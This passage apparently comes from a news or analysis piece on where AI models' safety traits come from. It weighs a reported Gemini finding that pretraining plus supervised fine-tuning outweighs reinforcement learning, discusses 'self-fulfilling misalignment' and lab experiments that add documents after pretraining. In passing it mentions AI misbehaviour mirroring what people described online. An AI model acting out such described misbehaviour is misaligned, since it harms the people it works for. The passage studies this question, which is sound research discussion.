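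Its emphasis on reinforcement learning doesn't fit the evidence from Gemini very well. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-related traits seem to come from the combination of pretraining and fine-tuning on examples, not from reinforcement learning. The researchers had not expected this, and they warn that it may not hold for other models or later versions of Gemini. The finding also doesn't show how much comes from pretraining alone. The test of negative emotion gives a hint. After both base models had trained on Olmo's data, Gemini's expressed significantly more negative emotion than Olmo's, so something from before fine-tuning had survived.

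Turner thinks the mechanism behind self-fulfilling misalignment is probably real. He told Transformer that much of the misbehavior in AI models closely resembles what people had already described online. That resemblance is weak evidence, because the people who wrote about these risks may have predicted them correctly.

In their experiments with documents, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all added the documents after pretraining and left the pretraining corpus itself unchanged. OpenAI's negative result could therefore mean that pretraining matters little, in which case the honesty of the people in the corpus would hardly matter for a finished assistant. Or it could mean only that a short stage of extra training can't change what the model learned from trillions of earlier tokens. In that case, the honesty of those people could matter a great deal, and a few hundred million tokens about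 honest colleagues would be too few to change its effect.
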